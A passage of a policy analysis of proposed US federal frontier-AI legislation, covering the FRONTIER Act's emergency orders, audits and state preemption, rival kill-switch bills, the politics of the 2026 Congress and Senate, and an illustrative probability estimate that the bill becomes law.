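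The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and the Secretary could issue one without warning if the danger left no time to give it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

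This is stronger than anything in the state laws, and in one respect stronger than SB 1047, which would have required California's attorney general to ask a court to stop a developer. But the threshold is high, because the Secretary must find a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and poor testing alone would not qualify.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause might appeal to developers because it would protect companies from improvised orders. It could also limit the government's response to an emergency the drafters had not foreseen.

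Much would depend on who ran the Commerce Department. The Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work, so an administration that disliked the law could delay that duty for years by licensing nobody. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would miss cheaper models that turned out to be dangerous applies here too.

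### A narrower ban on state laws, with no end date

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they manage it, or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this restriction is meant to displace.

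California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive this version because it isn't about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the clause covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. The July bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The sponsors narrowed the ban but also removed the June draft's three-year expiry date, so preemption under the July text would be permanent. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described a three-year limit in September, which fits the June draft. Even if the Commerce Department enforced the law weakly, a state that wanted stricter audits would have to persuade Congress to change it.

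The ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits, and the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Until then, California couldn't enforce its requirements and the federal ones wouldn't yet be in effect. Adding a single sentence to delay preemption until the federal duties began would fix this.

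The wording might also cause lawsuits. The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because companies already have to meet them. The sponsors' summary is strong evidence that they intended the clause to cover SB 53.

### Trahan's November revisions and the rival bills

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The revisions would also create a new office in the Commerce Department and add corrective orders. These orders would address the July bill's main weakness by letting officials require a developer to fix a problem before it became an emergency.

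| Version | Duties on developers | Enforcement | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published safety frameworks; auditing standards | Up to $1 million a day | Displaced for three years, along with other laws on model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks that meet federal minimums; yearly audits; incident reports within 72 hours; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders to suspend a model | Displaced permanently in three areas |
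| Trahan's revisions, November | Build on the July bill | Add corrective orders | Allowed to be stricter than the federal rules |

The July bill is a strong binding rule because it requires audits and lets officials stop a model, and the November revisions would make it stronger. The June draft also counts as strong if its auditing standards would have been mandatory. A law that required only published frameworks and incident reports would be weak. If it also kept the July bill's preemption clause, the country would have less regulation than it has now, because the law would cancel Illinois's audit requirement without replacing it.

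Two other House proposals focus on emergencies. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would give the government emergency power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to act (Office of Congressman Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu and Moran's bill would revive the shutdown duty that Wiener dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

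These bills are hard to reconcile because the FRONTIER Act would give emergency power to Commerce and bar other departments from using theirs, unless another law expressly said otherwise. Congress would have to choose a department or write rules for sharing the power. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed putting oversight in a third department, Energy, where a testing programme would assess dangers such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it".

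### How the safety groups changed their minds

Preemption was the main reason safety groups opposed the June draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Brad Carson, who leads both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. Public First opposes preemption without a strong federal standard, so Carson evidently thought the draft did not provide one.

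The July bill won over several critics. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it a step in the right direction but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but backed the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

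These endorsements come from a sponsor's press releases, which leave out opponents. Roll Call reported in September that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The July bill also only partly meets ARI's conditions. ARI wants preemption to be narrow and conditional, and it wants the government to check models itself at first because a market of independent private assessors doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would rely on that market from the start.

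A group on the other side of the election spending also endorsed the July bill. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group whose Kansas advertisement warned against left-wing regulation of AI, praised the bill's "targeted, risk-based approach". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked its light touch. Bullock had praised the bill as a safety measure. Support on such different grounds could help it attract votes from both parties, but the coalition could break up when the Commerce Department has to decide what the audits involve.

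### Companies, state officials and the White House

Leading the Future says it wants a uniform national framework, which fits the July bill's preemption clause much better than the November revisions. A federal floor would let New York or Illinois keep adding requirements, which is what the network was created to prevent. The network accepted modest disclosure rules in New York, but outside audits and emergency orders would be harder for it to accept.

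OpenAI and Anthropic are probably easier to satisfy. Both supported Illinois's audits and have asked for federal rules. But the July bill would add licensed verifiers and a power to stop their models, so they may not support all of it.

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a plan to slow AI development. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Brockman is also one of the main donors to the network that opposes strict regulation.

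Neither proposal is binding, since each company could drop its own at any time, but they could still affect Congress. Senators who want legislation can point out that the leading developers now accept delays, which weakens the claim that any delay would hand victory to China, while those who oppose it can say that the companies are solving the problem themselves. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had made the latter argument in September, when he told reporters that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to.

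The July bill gives state officials more reason to support it than the 2025 moratorium did. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But the US attorney general could stop a state's lawsuit by filing a federal one over the same violations. The June draft had a similar provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A state that distrusted the Justice Department would worry that the department might take over a case to settle it cheaply.

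The White House's position has changed more than once. Bullock wrote in July that the administration had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, but that its officials' attitude had shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities in April. In its March recommendation, the administration had asked Congress for preemption, which both versions of Obernolte and Trahan's bill offered. But in September, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, adding that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. The November revisions would remove the part of the bill he had wanted most.

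### Committees and the fight over who leads the Senate

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democratic chairs will decide which bills their committees consider, and Johnson will no longer control what reaches the House floor. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

House Democrats still disagree about how to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. A House majority makes the second group more ambitious, because Democrats no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill there. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate, so the strictest bill that can pass the House may not become law.

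The Commerce Committee is the most likely place for a frontier bill in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, who would normally become its chair as the senior Democrat, opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak, and in September she called for independent testing. That month Ted Cruz, who then chaired the committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who had also been working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described their negotiations as the most likely route to a law in 2026 but reported that Cantwell had concerns. The talks had stopped by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

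The contest to lead the Senate's Democratic majority has complicated the question of where to write the bill. On 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) published his letter to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress, including support for outside evaluation of models, and proposed a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Such a ban would go well beyond any of the House bills.

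Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He preferred a joint committee of both chambers and both parties, with existing committees keeping their oversight of AI companies. Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

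A new committee could give AI steady attention and hire expert staff, but it might not help a law pass sooner. Hickenlooper asked for one with "power and resources" but didn't say whether it could send bills to the floor. If it couldn't, the Commerce Committee would still have to write the law. If it could, the two committees might argue over jurisdiction for months before either considered a bill.

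The leadership contest was still open on 30 November. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) urged the winner not to repeat Schumer's 2023 decision to do much of the Senate's AI work in private. They also cited exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The pollsters combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted audits of frontier models. It does give senators a reason to show voters they are acting on AI.

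### Sixty votes, and then the president

Hickenlooper estimated in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, fewer than the seven Democrats Republicans needed for preemption in 2025. Hawley is the most obvious candidate, given his testing bill. Cruz and Thune have tried to negotiate an AI law, though probably one less strict than the FRONTIER Act. Other Republicans might follow Thune if he supported a compromise.

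Preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer these senators. Under the July clause, a Republican could vote for the bill as a single national standard that replaces the rules of three Democratic states, whereas a vote for a federal floor would add federal duties to the state ones. Trahan's revisions therefore make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House and harder in the Senate. One possible compromise would combine a ceiling that expires after a few years, as in the June draft, with the July bill's stronger audits.

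A Senate majority could also change its rules to let the bill pass with 51 votes, but the president could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. With 56 Democratic seats, at least 11 Republican senators would have to oppose their own president on an issue he has called a hoax.

Trump might still sign federal frontier rules into law. He has repeatedly asked Congress for a single federal standard, and another serious incident could change his view of the risks. Congress could also put the rules in the annual defence bill, which he would be reluctant to veto. He suggested that route in 2025 for a law that would have restrained the states.

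### Where the industry's money matters most

Election spending probably gives the industry the most leverage while a committee is deciding a bill's text. Only a few members take part at that stage, the details are technical, and few voters notice changes, as when California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

Small edits to several clauses of the FRONTIER Act would have large effects. Raising the spending test for very large developers from $10 billion to $30 billion could exempt some of them from the verifiers. Changing "audit" to "review", or letting companies certify themselves until enough auditors were available, would make the bill much weaker. A committee member could present any of these edits as a technical improvement, and a lobbyist with access to that member would be well placed to suggest it.

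Spending matters less at the next stage, where opponents need 41 senators to sustain a filibuster. Republicans would have 44 if Democrats won all 56 seats that Hickenlooper mentioned, and most of those Republicans already have partisan reasons to vote no. Spending could still matter for the last two or three, particularly if they expect a primary challenge before the vote. A network built to elect members of Congress has no direct use at the White House, though donors who know the president can call him.

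### A worked estimate

Most published assessments of the bill's chances don't give a probability. For example, Bullock wrote in July that passing such legislation seemed "like a pretty heavy lift", and Roll Call judged in September that action before the midterms was unlikely. A useful forecast would need a deadline and a definition of success. A disclosure law that displaced state audits would count as a binding frontier rule under some definitions, but as a defeat for safety advocates under others.

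This example is about whether a strong binding rule, such as the July bill, will become federal law by 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends. The probabilities in the second column are illustrative assumptions, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Assumed probability | Overall result if this step were 20 points likelier |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes a strong bill | 70% | 8.8% |
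| A Senate committee approves it with its strong provisions intact | 70% | 8.8% |
| At least 60 senators vote to end debate, and the Senate passes it | 40% | 10.3% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 35% | 10.8% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.35, or about 6.9 percent. The first two are fairly high because Democrats will run the committees and the House floor, and the last two are lower because they depend on Republicans. The fourth is as high as 0.35 because a bill that had already won over several Republican senators would probably contain something Trump wanted.

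The overall probability depends most on the president's decision. It would rise to almost 20 percent if his signature were certain, compared with 17 percent if the 60 Senate votes were certain. This small difference follows from the assumption that his signature is the least likely step, since adding a fixed number of points to one step raises the overall probability most when that step is the least likely. Someone who thinks the filibuster is a bigger obstacle than Trump would conclude that the 60 votes matter more.

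The steps also depend on one another because the bill's approach to preemption affects each of them. A federal floor is the change that would most please the bill's supporters. Suppose it raised the first two probabilities to 80 percent, because Democrats would like the bill more, but cut the last two to 30 and 20 percent. The bill's overall chance of becoming law would then fall by nearly half, to about 3.8 percent.
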